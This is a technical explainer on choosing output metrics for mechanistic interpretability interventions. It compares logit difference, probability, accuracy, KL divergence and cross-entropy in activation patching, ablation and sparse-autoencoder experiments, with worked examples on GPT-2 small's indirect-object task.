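# Choosing output metrics for measuring the effects of interpretability interventions

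## Interventions on activations and the predictions they change

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. Much of its evidence comes from interventions. A researcher runs a language model on some text, changes one of its internal values (an activation) partway through, lets the computation finish, and looks at how the prediction changes. If removing a component makes the prediction much worse, the component probably contributes to it. But a language model's prediction is a list of tens of thousands of probabilities, and an intervention usually shifts all of them at least a little, so the researcher has to decide which shifts count and by how much. An output metric is a rule for doing this. It compares the altered model's output with some standard and returns a score.

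### From activations to probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still study, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Training adjusts the model to assign high probability to each next token in a large body of text.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer's computation as a running sum. At each token position the model holds a vector called the residual stream. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, feedforward layers transform the information already at that position, and each adds its output to the vector. In GPT-2 small, the vector has 768 entries, and there are twelve layers with twelve attention heads each. Later components take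 the running sum as input, so changing one head in the third layer can alter everything downstream.

After the last layer the model normalises the vector at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a raw score, its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

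Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The outcome is the model's predictive distribution, a probability for every possible next token.

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit is meaningful only relative to the others. If one token's logit exceeds another's by d, the first token is exp(d) times as probable as the second, whatever the other logits are. A token's probability, however, depends on all the logits. For example, if a vocabulary has only three tokens, "Mary", "John" and "her", with logits 4, 2 and 1, the softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If an intervention lowers the logit of "Mary" to 2 and leaves the other logits unchanged, the probabilities become about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The probability of "John" almost quadruples even though its logit is the same.

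### The indirect-object prompt

The most familiar test case in the field is a sentence with a name missing at the end: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John", the subject. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named this task indirect object identification (IOI) and set out to explain how GPT-2 small does it. They generated prompts from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Every prompt can be solved by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. Over 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name more probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. Its average probability for the right name was 49%, so about half the probability went to the rest of the vocabulary.

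Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) applies it to the same model and explains that the task is attractive because the right answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy, and because the template varies only in ways the researcher controls.

### Patching from one prompt to another

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* pairs the sentence above with "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", where the right answer is "John". Researchers call the original the clean prompt and its partner the corrupted prompt, though the partner's wording is equally natural. Both prompts are in English, mention John and Mary, and stop partway through a second clause, where a name should come next. The parts of the model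 that process these shared features should behave similarly on both prompts. Swapping activations between the prompts therefore changes those parts little and exposes the ones that track who is giving the bag to whom.

To test a single attention head, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, saves the head's output, and then substitutes it for the head's output during a run on the clean prompt. All later components recompute from the substituted value. If "Mary" no longer ranks above "John", the head's clean output was necessary for the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising. In denoising, the researcher instead saves the head's output on the clean prompt and substitutes it into a run on the corrupted one. If "Mary" now ranks above "John", the head's clean output was sufficient to restore the answer.

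The clean run is the unaltered model on the clean prompt, and P is its predictive distribution. The intervened run is the model with the intervention in place, and Q is its predictive distribution. Denoising also requires a corrupted run, which is the unaltered model on the corrupted prompt, because the intervened run uses that prompt and the researcher wants to know how far the patch moves the model's predictions from that baseline. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, record clean, corrupted and patched runs, and measure the patch by how much of the clean behaviour it restores.

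Noising and denoising can lead to quite different conclusions about the same model. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two toy circuits. In the first, component C produces the right output only if A and B both carry the right signal. Noising either one breaks the output, so noising identifies both. Denoising only one doesn't restore the output, because the other still carries the corrupted signal. In the second circuit, C needs the right signal from only one of them, so denoising either restores the output, while noising only one leaves it intact.

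In real models, some components compensate when others are removed. Wang and colleagues identified three "Name Mover Heads" that copy the correct name to the output, then knocked out all three at once. The average logit difference between the correct and incorrect names fell by only 5%, because other heads changed their output and made up most of the loss. A researcher who judged the Name Mover Heads only by how much removing them hurt the model would have thought them nearly irrelevant.

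Nanda's own experiment, a successful use of patching, denoises the residual stream one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, only a patch at the second mention of a name (the giver) restores "Mary". From around layers 7 and 8 onward, the patch that works is at the final token. So information about who is giving moves from one position to the other at that depth. The experiment doesn't show how the model recognises that a name should come next, because that is true of both prompts.

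The choice of corrupted prompt limits what an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda list half a dozen ways to corrupt the IOI sentence. Swapping the two names in the opening clause changes the answer's position but not the answer itself. Using a third name for the giver removes the repetition that the task depends on. Other researchers skip the second prompt and instead add random noise to the model's representation of the key word. Zhang and Nanda argue against this, citing tentative evidence that the noise produces internal states that normal text does not.

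### Zeros, averages and reconstructions

The crudest intervention is zero ablation, which replaces an activation with zeros. Zero is an arbitrary choice, because later components may rely on the activation's usual average as a constant, and zeroing removes that average along with everything else in the activation. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and instead used mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a set of reference prompts.

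Averaging removes the information that varies across the reference prompts and keeps what they share, so the choice of prompts matters here too. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, whereas an average over IOI prompts would still have carried the information that some name occurs twice. They averaged separately for each template, so that the word at a given position always had the same grammatical role. The resulting averages keep the grammatical information but not the information about the names.

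A different kind of substitution tests a description of an activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds an activation from a few active features, in the hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form. An encoder turns the activation x into a longer list of feature strengths h, most of them zero, and a decoder turns h back into an approximation x̂:

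h = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dh + c

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the SAE learns the values of W, b, D and c. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. The number of features varies widely between SAEs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) uses four times as many features as the activation has entries and allows 64 of them to be active at once. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) uses 46,080 features for GPT-2 small's 768 entries.

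To test the SAE, the researcher replaces x with x̂ and lets the model continue running, this time hoping that the prediction barely changes. If the prediction gets worse, the reconstruction has lost something the model was using. Delisle and Tan call the resulting rise in the model's loss the splice cost. They also intervene on single features, setting one to zero inside the reconstruction. They compare the result to a baseline in which the model runs with the intact SAE, so that damage from the splice is not attributed to the feature.

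### Circuits and faithfulness

A single patch identifies one component, but most behaviour involves many at once. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the cause of some behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit for IOI has 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Nanda calls the concept fuzzy and wonders whether a model with a separate neuron for each capital letter that can follow a full stop has one circuit for this task or 26.

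To run a circuit by itself, researchers keep its parts working normally and replace everything outside it with zeros, averages or activations from another prompt. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit's output then matches the full model's. Some researchers replace whole components, while others replace individual connections, so that a head's output reaches some later components unchanged and others in corrupted form. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) replaces individual connections and measures faithfulness on a scale where the full model scores 1.

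There is no standard procedure for these tests. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices that any such test involves, including the replacement value and the token positions. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way. The tests also put the circuit in unnatural conditions, because its parts compute normally but some of their inputs come from the replacements. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this change context distortion in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*

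A faithful circuit can perform the task on its own, but the full model may not depend on it, as the Name Mover Heads showed. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore adds a measure called "kill", which is the damage caused by patching only the circuit. Matching outputs also do not guarantee matching computation. Braun and colleagues trained some SAEs only to preserve the model's final prediction. The predictions stayed close to the original model's, but the activations in the layers between the SAE and the output differed from the original much more than with ordinary SAEs.

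### What to compare the output with

The intervened distribution Q needs something to stand beside it, and researchers have three candidates.

To use a designated answer, the researcher chooses "Mary" as the correct answer beforehand and checks its value under Q, often relative to a chosen wrong answer. Logit difference, for example, is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This approach requires a task with known answers, which the IOI templates provide but ordinary text mostly does not.

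The model's clean prediction, P, is available for any text. KL divergence measures how far Q, the prediction after the intervention, has moved from P across the whole vocabulary. It does this by averaging log(P/Q) with P as the weights. When P is the reference, a circuit should reproduce the model's mistakes too. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) scores circuits against the model's choice among a set of candidate answers, right or wrong, and Geng and colleagues do the same on most of their tasks. If the full model wrongly answers "John", a circuit that answers "Mary" has failed. That seems right when the aim is to explain the model rather than improve it.

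Lastly, R is the true probability distribution over the next token of text, given a context. We can't observe R directly, because a corpus shows only the one token that came next in each place. Cross-entropy scores the model against those tokens by averaging the negative log probabilities it gave them. In a real story, John might well have given the bag to the cashier. The next token would then be "the", and a model that had put nearly all its probability on "Mary" would score badly there, even if it was good at identifying indirect objects.

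These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same intervention. If the clean prediction P is poor, an intervention may move Q away from P and closer to R, which counts as damage when Q is compared with P and as improvement when it is compared with R. Braun and colleagues used both comparisons. They trained their SAEs to keep Q close to P, then reported how much the substitution raised the cross-entropy on real text.

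### Why one number

Zhang and Nanda patched every attention head in GPT-2 small, one at a time, and averaged the results over 500 IOI prompts. With 144 heads and about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, an experiment of that size yields about 3.6 billion changes in probability, which is too many to read. There is also no natural way to rank one long list of changes against another. Suppose removing one head shifts ten percentage points of probability from "Mary" to "John", while removing another shifts ten points from "Mary" to thousands of unrelated words. Whether these effects are equal depends on whether the gain for "John" matters, which the probabilities alone don't determine.

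Automated methods need a numerical output metric even more than people do. The circuit-finding algorithm ACDC removes connections one at a time and checks after each removal whether the output has changed too much. Ferrando and colleagues write the effect of a patch as diff(clean output, patched output), where diff can be any of several functions. Common choices are KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference.

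## Measures tied to one answer: logit difference, probability and accuracy

On the indirect-object prompt, "Mary" is the right answer and "John" is the wrong one, so one way to score an intervention is to measure how it changes the model's output for those two names. Researchers use several measures for this, all computed from the same logits.

Logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John", and it is positive when the model assigns "Mary" the higher probability. Probability is the softmax value of "Mary". Log probability is the natural logarithm of that value, which is 0 when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0. Task loss is the negative log probability averaged over the prompts of a task. Rank is the number of tokens with a higher logit than "Mary", so the token with the highest logit has rank 0. Accuracy is the share of prompts on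 which the right answer ranks first.

Ranking "Mary" first can mean ranking it above "John" or above every other token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 small's 99.3% accuracy on this task is based only on the comparison with "John", so a prompt counts as correct if "Mary" ranks above "John", even when the model's top prediction is "the".

If one token's logit is higher than another's by d, the first token is exp(d) times as probable as the second. The difference between their log probabilities therefore equals the difference between their logits, and Heimersheim and Nanda treat the two as one measure.

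To see how the measures diverge, suppose the model has only two possible answers and the logit difference is d. The probability of the right answer is then 1/(1 + exp(−d)). The three interventions below each raise d by 2.

| Logit difference | Probability | Log probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | 0.002 to 0.018 | −6.00 to −4.02 | 0 to 0 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.27 to 0.73 | −1.31 to −0.31 | 0 to 1 |
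| 4 to 6 | 0.982 to 0.998 | −0.018 to −0.002 | 1 to 1 |

The three effects are equal when measured by logit difference. Measured by probability, the middle one is about thirty times as large as either of the others. Measured by log probability, the top one is the largest and the bottom one is close to zero. Accuracy changes only in the middle case.

### Ceilings and thresholds

The bottom row of the table shows saturation. Once the model gives the right answer a probability close to 1, log probability can barely rise, however much the logit increases. Probability is also capped at the top, and it can't fall below zero.

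Heimersheim and Nanda patch GPT-2 medium at successive layers on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" and plot each measure. The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15, when its logit passes those of the last few competitors, but barely reflects any other change. Around layer 17, a modest rise in logit difference produces a large rise in probability. After that, probability and log probability both flatten. Much of the sharpness in the probability curve comes from the softmax, so that curve alone would make layer 17 look more decisive than it is.

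The ceiling also depends on how confident the model was to begin with. If the clean run gives the answer a probability of 0.2, restoring an activation usually can't add more than about 0.2. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used the probability of the right answer to compare ordinary language models with masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. Facts that a model was confident about gave sharper peaks, so a difference between models could have reflected their confidence rather than where they process facts. To control for this, the paper grouped facts by the clean model's confidence and compared models within each group. The peak for the diffusion model LLaDA was still only 18 to 57% as high as that of its ordinary counterpart, LLaMA.

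Accuracy and rank are hard to interpret because several components usually contribute to an answer and no single one decides it. Suppose the correct answer's logit leads by 4 and three components contribute 1.5 each. Removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged, so accuracy assigns all three an effect of zero. If the lead is only 1, removing any one flips the answer, so each seems solely responsible. Geng and colleagues note that a small change near a decision boundary can flip an answer while a larger change elsewhere leaves it unchanged.

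In a patching experiment in *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), replacing the attention output at one layer made the model newly choose the predicted answer in 1 of 80 prompt pairs, while replacing the whole residual stream at the same layer did so in 29. A count of changed answers doesn't show whether the attention patch had no effect in the other 79 pairs or moved the model partway. To measure such partial effects, *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how models pick the larger number, reports a rescaled logit difference alongside accuracy. At some positions patching changes almost no answers, but the logit difference still shows how far the patch moved the model.

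That study's main accuracy measure checks only the first token, which is the leading digit, so a number that starts correctly and then goes wrong still counts as correct. For its ablations, the study has the model generate the whole number and checks every digit. This takes more computation but is closer to what most people would mean by getting the answer right.

### Why contributions to logit difference nearly add up

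Write the residual stream's final vector as the sum a₁ + a₂ + … , where each aᵢ is one component's output, and write u(Mary) and u(John) for the two names' columns in the unembedding matrix. Then, apart from a constant,

logit difference = Σᵢ aᵢ · (u(Mary) − u(John)) / s

where s is the scale that the final normalisation divides by. Each term is one component's direct contribution. Researchers can read these contributions off a single run, a technique called direct logit attribution. No such breakdown exists for probability, because the softmax mixes all the contributions together.

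Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logits are the natural unit for a transformer. For example, a component that always subtracted 1 from the logit of any repeated name would add 1 to the logit difference on the IOI prompt, whatever the other components did. Its effect on the probability of "Mary" could be large or tiny, depending on the logits produced by the rest of the model.

The sum is only approximate. Removing a component changes s, usually by a little, and, more seriously, later components may respond to the removal. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 small that responds in this way, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero). When earlier layers already favour a word that has appeared in the text, 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. On the IOI prompt, that word is "Mary". If the Name Mover Heads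 stop promoting "Mary", 10.7 lowers its logit by less.

McDougall and colleagues removed the three Name Mover Heads and recorded how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed. Head 10.7 and a similar head, 11.10, together accounted for 39% of the total compensation. Dividing up compensation this way requires an additive measure. But the result means that a head's contribution in the clean run is a poor guide to the effect of removing it.

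### Components that raise both names

Suppose a head raises the logit of every name by the same amount whenever the next word should be a name. Removing it lowers the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, so the logit difference doesn't change. Zhang and Nanda consider this a strength of the metric. The head helps the model predict a name but doesn't help it choose between the two, so it shouldn't count as part of the IOI circuit.

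Probability and log probability do register an equal change to both names' logits. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 on this task. A typical prompt might then give "Mary" its average probability of 0.49, "John" 0.014 and all other tokens together 0.496. If removing a head lowers both names' logits by 2 and leaves the others unchanged, the probability of "Mary" falls to about 0.12 and its log probability drops by 1.4 nats, while the logit difference stays at 3.56.

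*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes logit difference as the generally recommended measure, citing this control and the linearity of logit difference in the residual stream. Whether the control is useful depends on the question. Logit difference would not help a researcher who wants to know how the model recognises that a name comes next. That researcher should use the probability of "Mary" or, better, the total probability of all names.

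### When damage looks like recovery

The logit difference can rise because the right answer's logit rises or because the wrong answer's logit falls. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this is a particular problem for denoising. The corrupted run assigns a high probability to the wrong answer, so anything that disrupts the model will lower that probability.

The corrupted run has the same numbers reversed, with "John" at 0.49 and "Mary" at 0.014, so its logit difference is −3.56. Suppose a patch damages the model so badly that all 50,000 tokens become equally likely. The logit difference rises to 0, which is halfway from the corrupted run's −3.56 to the clean run's 3.56. On a scale where the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1, the patch therefore scores 0.5, even though the probability of "Mary" has fallen from 0.014 to 0.00002.

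In noising, the same damage lowers the logit difference from 3.56 to 0, which looks like the loss of a component that was necessary for choosing between the names. A fall well below zero would be better evidence of such a loss, because indiscriminate damage doesn't usually make the model prefer "John".

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the two answers separately. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) does this for Gemma 3-12B, an open model from Google, to find which attention heads make it abandon its original answer when someone negates the question. Undoing negation's effect on one head's reading of the answer tokens raised the original answer's log probability by 0.129 nats and lowered the alternative's by 0.028. More than four-fifths of the change in the gap therefore comes from the original answer, which the gap alone would not show. The head's output also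 promotes words related to black, whereas the alternative the model produces is "Blue". It seems that the head suppresses the old answer and other components determine the new one.

Another safeguard is to require the two answers to keep a reasonable share of the probability. *Test, then Route* (2026) records a change of answer only if the two labels together still have a probability of at least 0.30. The threshold is arbitrary, but some rule of this kind is necessary when accuracy compares only two answers. Otherwise, if an intervention badly damages the model, "Mary" will still be more probable than "John" about half the time by chance, and denoising will appear to have restored the correct answer on about half the prompts.

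### Questions with more than two answers

Many tasks have several acceptable answers, and researchers have extended logit difference in ways that are less alike than they look.

*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) asks models whether an action is morally acceptable and adds up the probabilities of four tokens for each verdict. The tokens for the acceptable verdict include "Acceptable", "acceptable" and "yes". The paper's measure is the logarithm of one total minus the logarithm of the other. Like logit difference, it is unaffected by a component that raises the logits of all eight tokens equally, and it still shows shifts when one verdict is unlikely. The second property mattered because in 59% of the examples the probability of "Acceptable" was below 0.1, and changes in probability were negligible.

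In the greater-than task, a model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", and any number above 45 is correct. Zhang and Nanda measure performance as the sum of the logits for the later years minus the sum for the earlier ones. There are 54 two-digit numbers above 45 and only 45 below it, so adding 1 to every logit raises this measure by 9 without changing any probability. A component that promotes numbers in general would therefore seem to be helping. Summing logits also gives a year with almost no probability the same weight as the most probable one.

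Taking an average avoids the imbalance. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies models that describe their confidence in one of ten phrases, such as "Highly likely", and subtracts the mean logit of the other nine from the logit of the original choice. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the right option's logit with the change in the mean of all four options. It includes the mean because some components support the right answer by lowering the logits of the wrong ones, which the right answer's logit alone would not show. However, an average treats all the wrong options equally, so if the model is choosing mainly between two of them, a shift between those two may be mostly diluted.

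Some researchers prefer a difference of probabilities. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports it alongside logit difference for tasks where the answers' total probability varies a lot between prompts, or where neighbouring tokens receive much of the probability. For the greater-than task, the metric is the total probability of the correct years minus that of the incorrect years. The result lies between −1 and 1, which makes prompts easier to compare. It also falls toward zero if the model stops predicting years, so it can reveal damage that a logit difference would miss.

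This advantage disappears if the softmax covers only the two answers, as it does in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which scores "True" against "False" in this way. The probability difference is then simply a function of the logit difference d:

p(True) − p(False) = tanh(d/2)

The measure doesn't depend on the rest of the vocabulary, like logit difference, and it flattens at the extremes, like probability. It rises by 0.92 when d goes from −1 to 1, but by only 0.03 when d goes from 4 to 6.

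### Where facts are stored, by two measures

Zhang and Nanda tested in 2023 whether the choice of metric changes what researchers conclude. One of their experiments was on factual recall, which Kevin Meng and colleagues had studied in 2022 using probability as the metric. Meng and colleagues had argued that a model looks up a fact at the last token of the subject, in the early and middle feedforward layers.

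Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts with the same length but different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". They ran GPT-2 XL on one prompt from each pair and restored the feedforward outputs from the other, five adjacent layers at a time, at every token position. They divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens.

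The ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. Repeating the experiment with random noise in place of the second prompt gave ratios of 1.74 and 0.77, respectively, so in the noise version the two measures differ on which position matters more. The pattern held for other numbers of layers and for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

The shape of the softmax would explain at least part of this gap. GPT-2 XL's average logit difference on these prompts is 6.85, so a corrupted run starts at about −6.85. With only two possible answers, a patch that adds 2 to the logit difference raises the right answer's probability by 0.007, while a patch that adds 6 raises it by 0.30. The larger patch is three times as strong by logit difference and about 45 times as strong by probability. Measuring by probability could therefore make a moderate concentration of effects at the last subject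 token look dramatic. When the comparison uses real prompts, the last subject token still has the larger effect by both measures, so the result doesn't refute the claim that this token is important. But it makes the claim of a single special location much weaker.

### Heads that lower the right answer

Some components make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues found two such heads in the IOI circuit, 10.7 and 11.10, and called them Negative Name Mover Heads because they attend to a name and lower its logit. Zhang and Nanda tested whether patching GPT-2 small one head at a time would detect these two. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean.

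They corrupted the prompts by changing the giver's name, so that the other name became the right answer. Logit difference, probability and KL divergence all detected the same five helpful heads. Logit difference and KL divergence also detected both negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, but probability missed 11.10.

In the corrupted run, the original answer had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The mean effect across heads was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, which put the detection threshold, two standard deviations below the mean, at −0.027. A head therefore had to remove nearly all the remaining probability to be detected. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, so it was not detected.

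Two variations support this explanation. Adding noise to the giver's name instead left the original answer with a probability of 0.13, and the probability metric detected both heads. Replacing all the names with unrelated ones reduced the original answer's probability to 0.0005, and the probability metric detected neither head, although logit difference still could.

The floor is a particular problem for denoising. A noising experiment starts from the clean run, where "Mary" has a probability of about half, so there is room for it to rise when a negative head is disabled. If the clean probability were 0.99, however, the ceiling would hide negative components as the floor did here.

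Changing which names to corrupt altered the list of detected heads at least as much as changing the measure did. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the two names in the opening clause and left the giver unchanged, they detected all three Name Mover Heads and both negative heads with logit difference, only the three Name Movers with KL divergence, and only one Name Mover with probability.

Negative components also make a whole circuit harder to judge. Suppose three components contribute 3, 2 and −2 to a logit difference of 3. A circuit with only the first component reproduces the full model's score, though it leaves out the other two. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an unsolved problem. KL divergence helps because it penalises deviations in either direction, but it also penalises changes unrelated to the task.

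These heads can still help the model on other text. McDougall and colleagues removed head 10.7 while GPT-2 small processed ordinary web text and looked at the places where the model's loss rose most. In 80% of a sample of these, the head had been suppressing a word that the model was about to repeat. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the probability of "love", which leaves more for "war". The head reduces the model's overall loss and improves its calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match how often it is right. It counts as negative on the IOI task because the right answer there is always a word that has already appeared.

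### Which measure to use

Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference and advise against probability, mainly because of the negative heads. Their evidence comes from denoising experiments on models with up to 6 billion parameters.

The paper's other tasks give some support, but less than the headline cases. On the greater-than task with real corrupted prompts, logit difference detected five heads, and probability detected three of those five. On a task of completing Python documentation, only logit difference detected heads at the position of the relevant variable name, but all the measures identified the same two heads as most important at the end of the prompt. In both tasks, probability detected fewer heads than logit difference but did not contradict its results.

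They also examined a measure from earlier work on arithmetic, which divides the change in the right answer's probability by that probability in the corrupted run. The corrupted-run probability is usually tiny, so the division produced very sharp peaks, which a researcher could easily mistake for strong localisation.

Heimersheim and Nanda compare the options on four properties. Their comparison looks like this, with the column headings reworded:

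| Measure | Continuous | Linear in the model's confidence | Compares the names regardless of whether a name is likely | Can improve when a patch breaks the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logit of the answer | Yes | Usually | Yes | Maybe |
| Log probability | Yes | Not near probability 1 | No | No |
| Probability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Accuracy, rank | No | No | No | No |

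The third entry for the single logit seems too favorable, because a head that raises the logits of all names also raises the logit of "Mary". The paper itself says that this measure can pick up components that contribute to many logits at once. The last entry for accuracy is correct only if the right answer must have a higher logit than every other token in the vocabulary.

They recommend computing several measures, since running the model takes most of the compute, and including at least one that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits. If the measures disagree, they trust logit difference most. They think accuracy is a reasonable choice for confirming a circuit, because people often ultimately care whether the model answers correctly. They expect all the measures to agree at that stage, although Geng and colleagues have since found many cases where the measures disagree.

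In larger and newer models, it is also unclear whether a change in logit difference corresponds to a change in what the model does. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, checked this before using the measure. They studied anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate toward itself, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They turned 100 factual questions into multiple-choice questions with nine numerical options and put an irrelevant low or high number in front. The logit difference was the correct option's logit minus the logit of the option that matched the irrelevant number. For comparison, they calculated how far the model's average answer moved across all nine options.

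The logit difference fell in all four models for both low and high anchors, as expected if anchoring makes the irrelevant number more competitive. Across questions, its rank correlation with the movement of the average answer ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. The correlation was highest in the base models with high anchors and lowest in instruction-tuned Llama with high anchors. The two measures cannot match exactly, because the logit difference covers only two of the nine options, and an anchor can shift probability to the values in between.

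Owusu and colleagues' figures also show a risk in comparing models by logit difference. With high anchors, the average fall in logit difference was 1.41 in instruction-tuned Llama and 0.31 in the base model, so the tuned model appears more than four times as susceptible. Yet its average answer moved by only 0.023 of the range of options, compared with 0.042 for the base model. One possible cause is saturation, since a model that already strongly favors one option can undergo a large change in logits with little change in probability. Owusu and colleagues used logit difference only to locate the pathways inside each model, where its consistent direction was enough, and used the answers themselves to measure the size of the anchoring effect.

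## KL divergence and cross-entropy: two reference points for the whole distribution

Logit difference requires a right answer and a wrong answer, which most text doesn't have. A researcher who splices an SAE into a model and runs it on web text needs a metric that works at every token position. Researchers usually use KL divergence, which compares the model's predictions with those from the clean run, or cross-entropy, which compares them with the actual next token.

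If pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of token i in the clean and intervened runs, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms the result is in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Cross-entropy uses only one entry of each distribution. If the next token in the text is y, an intervention changes the cross-entropy at that position by

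log p(y) − log q(y)

and the researcher averages this over many positions. A positive result means that the intervention made the actual text less probable.

Delisle and Tan report how much cross-entropy rises after splicing SAE reconstructions into a model, and their results show the usual scale of such changes. In GPT-2, cross-entropy rose by 0.081 nats from a clean value of 3.96, which means the geometric mean probability of the next token fell by about 8%. In Pythia-6.9B, cross-entropy rose by 0.238 nats, and that probability fell by about 21%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the increase was 0.115 nats, and restoring the activation's component along a single dominant direction reduced the increase to 0.065 nats.

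KL divergence and cross-entropy both average log(p/q), but KL weights each token by its probability in the clean run, while cross-entropy weights it by how often it occurs in the text.

### Weighting, direction and sign

KL weights each token by its clean probability, so it is largely insensitive to changes in most of the vocabulary. If an intervention doubles the probability of a token that had probability 0.00001 in the clean run, the KL is about 0.000003 nats, and even thousands of such changes add up to very little.

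It also makes KL asymmetric. Suppose the clean run gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the intervention cuts it to 0.001, while all other tokens keep their relative proportions. KL(P‖Q) is then 2.76 nats. If the intervention instead raises a token from 0.001 to 0.5, KL(P‖Q) is 0.69 nats. KL(P‖Q) therefore penalises suppressing a token that was likely in the clean run more heavily than promoting one that was unlikely. Reverse KL, KL(Q‖P), swaps the two figures.

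Papers don't always put the two distributions in the same order, even when defining the same KL score. For the score in SAEBench, the test suite for SAEs, *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) puts the original model's distribution first, while *C²R* (2026) puts the SAE run's first. *JuDi* (2026) derives that both versions have the same leading term for small interventions, so the order hardly matters there. But the SAEBench score divides by the KL from setting the activation to zero, which usually isn't a small intervention, so the two versions could rank SAEs differently.

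The order matters more when KL is a training objective. *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) analyzes this for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The same algebra applies to an SAE trained to keep Q close to P, with the clean run as teacher. Suppose a token is likely under P but has almost no probability under Q. The gradient of KL(P‖Q) with respect to that token's logit is qᵢ − pᵢ, which approaches −pᵢ, so training still raises the token's probability. The gradient of KL(Q‖P) has qᵢ as a factor, so it approaches zero. KL(Q‖P) also cannot exceed the logarithm of 1 over the smallest clean probability, whereas KL(P‖Q) can grow without limit.

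Total variation distance, which is half the sum of |pᵢ − qᵢ|, is a symmetric alternative to KL. It lies between 0 and 1 and equals the largest change in the probability of any set of tokens. It is about 0.1 both when a token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and when it falls from 0.1 to 0.0001. KL(P‖Q) depends on ratios, so it is 0.02 nats in the first case and 0.60 nats in the second. Researchers may prefer total variation if they care about how often the model's output will change, or KL if they care whether the model has lost a possible output altogether. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is never more than √(KL/2), so a KL of 0.02 nats guarantees that no token's probability has changed by more than about 0.1.

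KL divergence measures how far an intervention moved the prediction but not whether the prediction improved, so an improvement and a deterioration of the same size can get the same score. The change in cross-entropy shows the direction, but when it is averaged, gains at some positions cancel losses at others. An average change of zero could mean that the intervention did nothing or that it had large effects in both directions.

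### What an average over tokens hides

Researchers normally report one mean KL over thousands or millions of positions. Suppose an intervention causes a KL of 0.01 nats at 990 positions and 5 nats at the other 10. The mean is 0.06 nats, and five-sixths of it comes from 1% of the positions. Another intervention could cause a KL of 0.06 nats at every position and have the same mean, although it never changes a prediction much.

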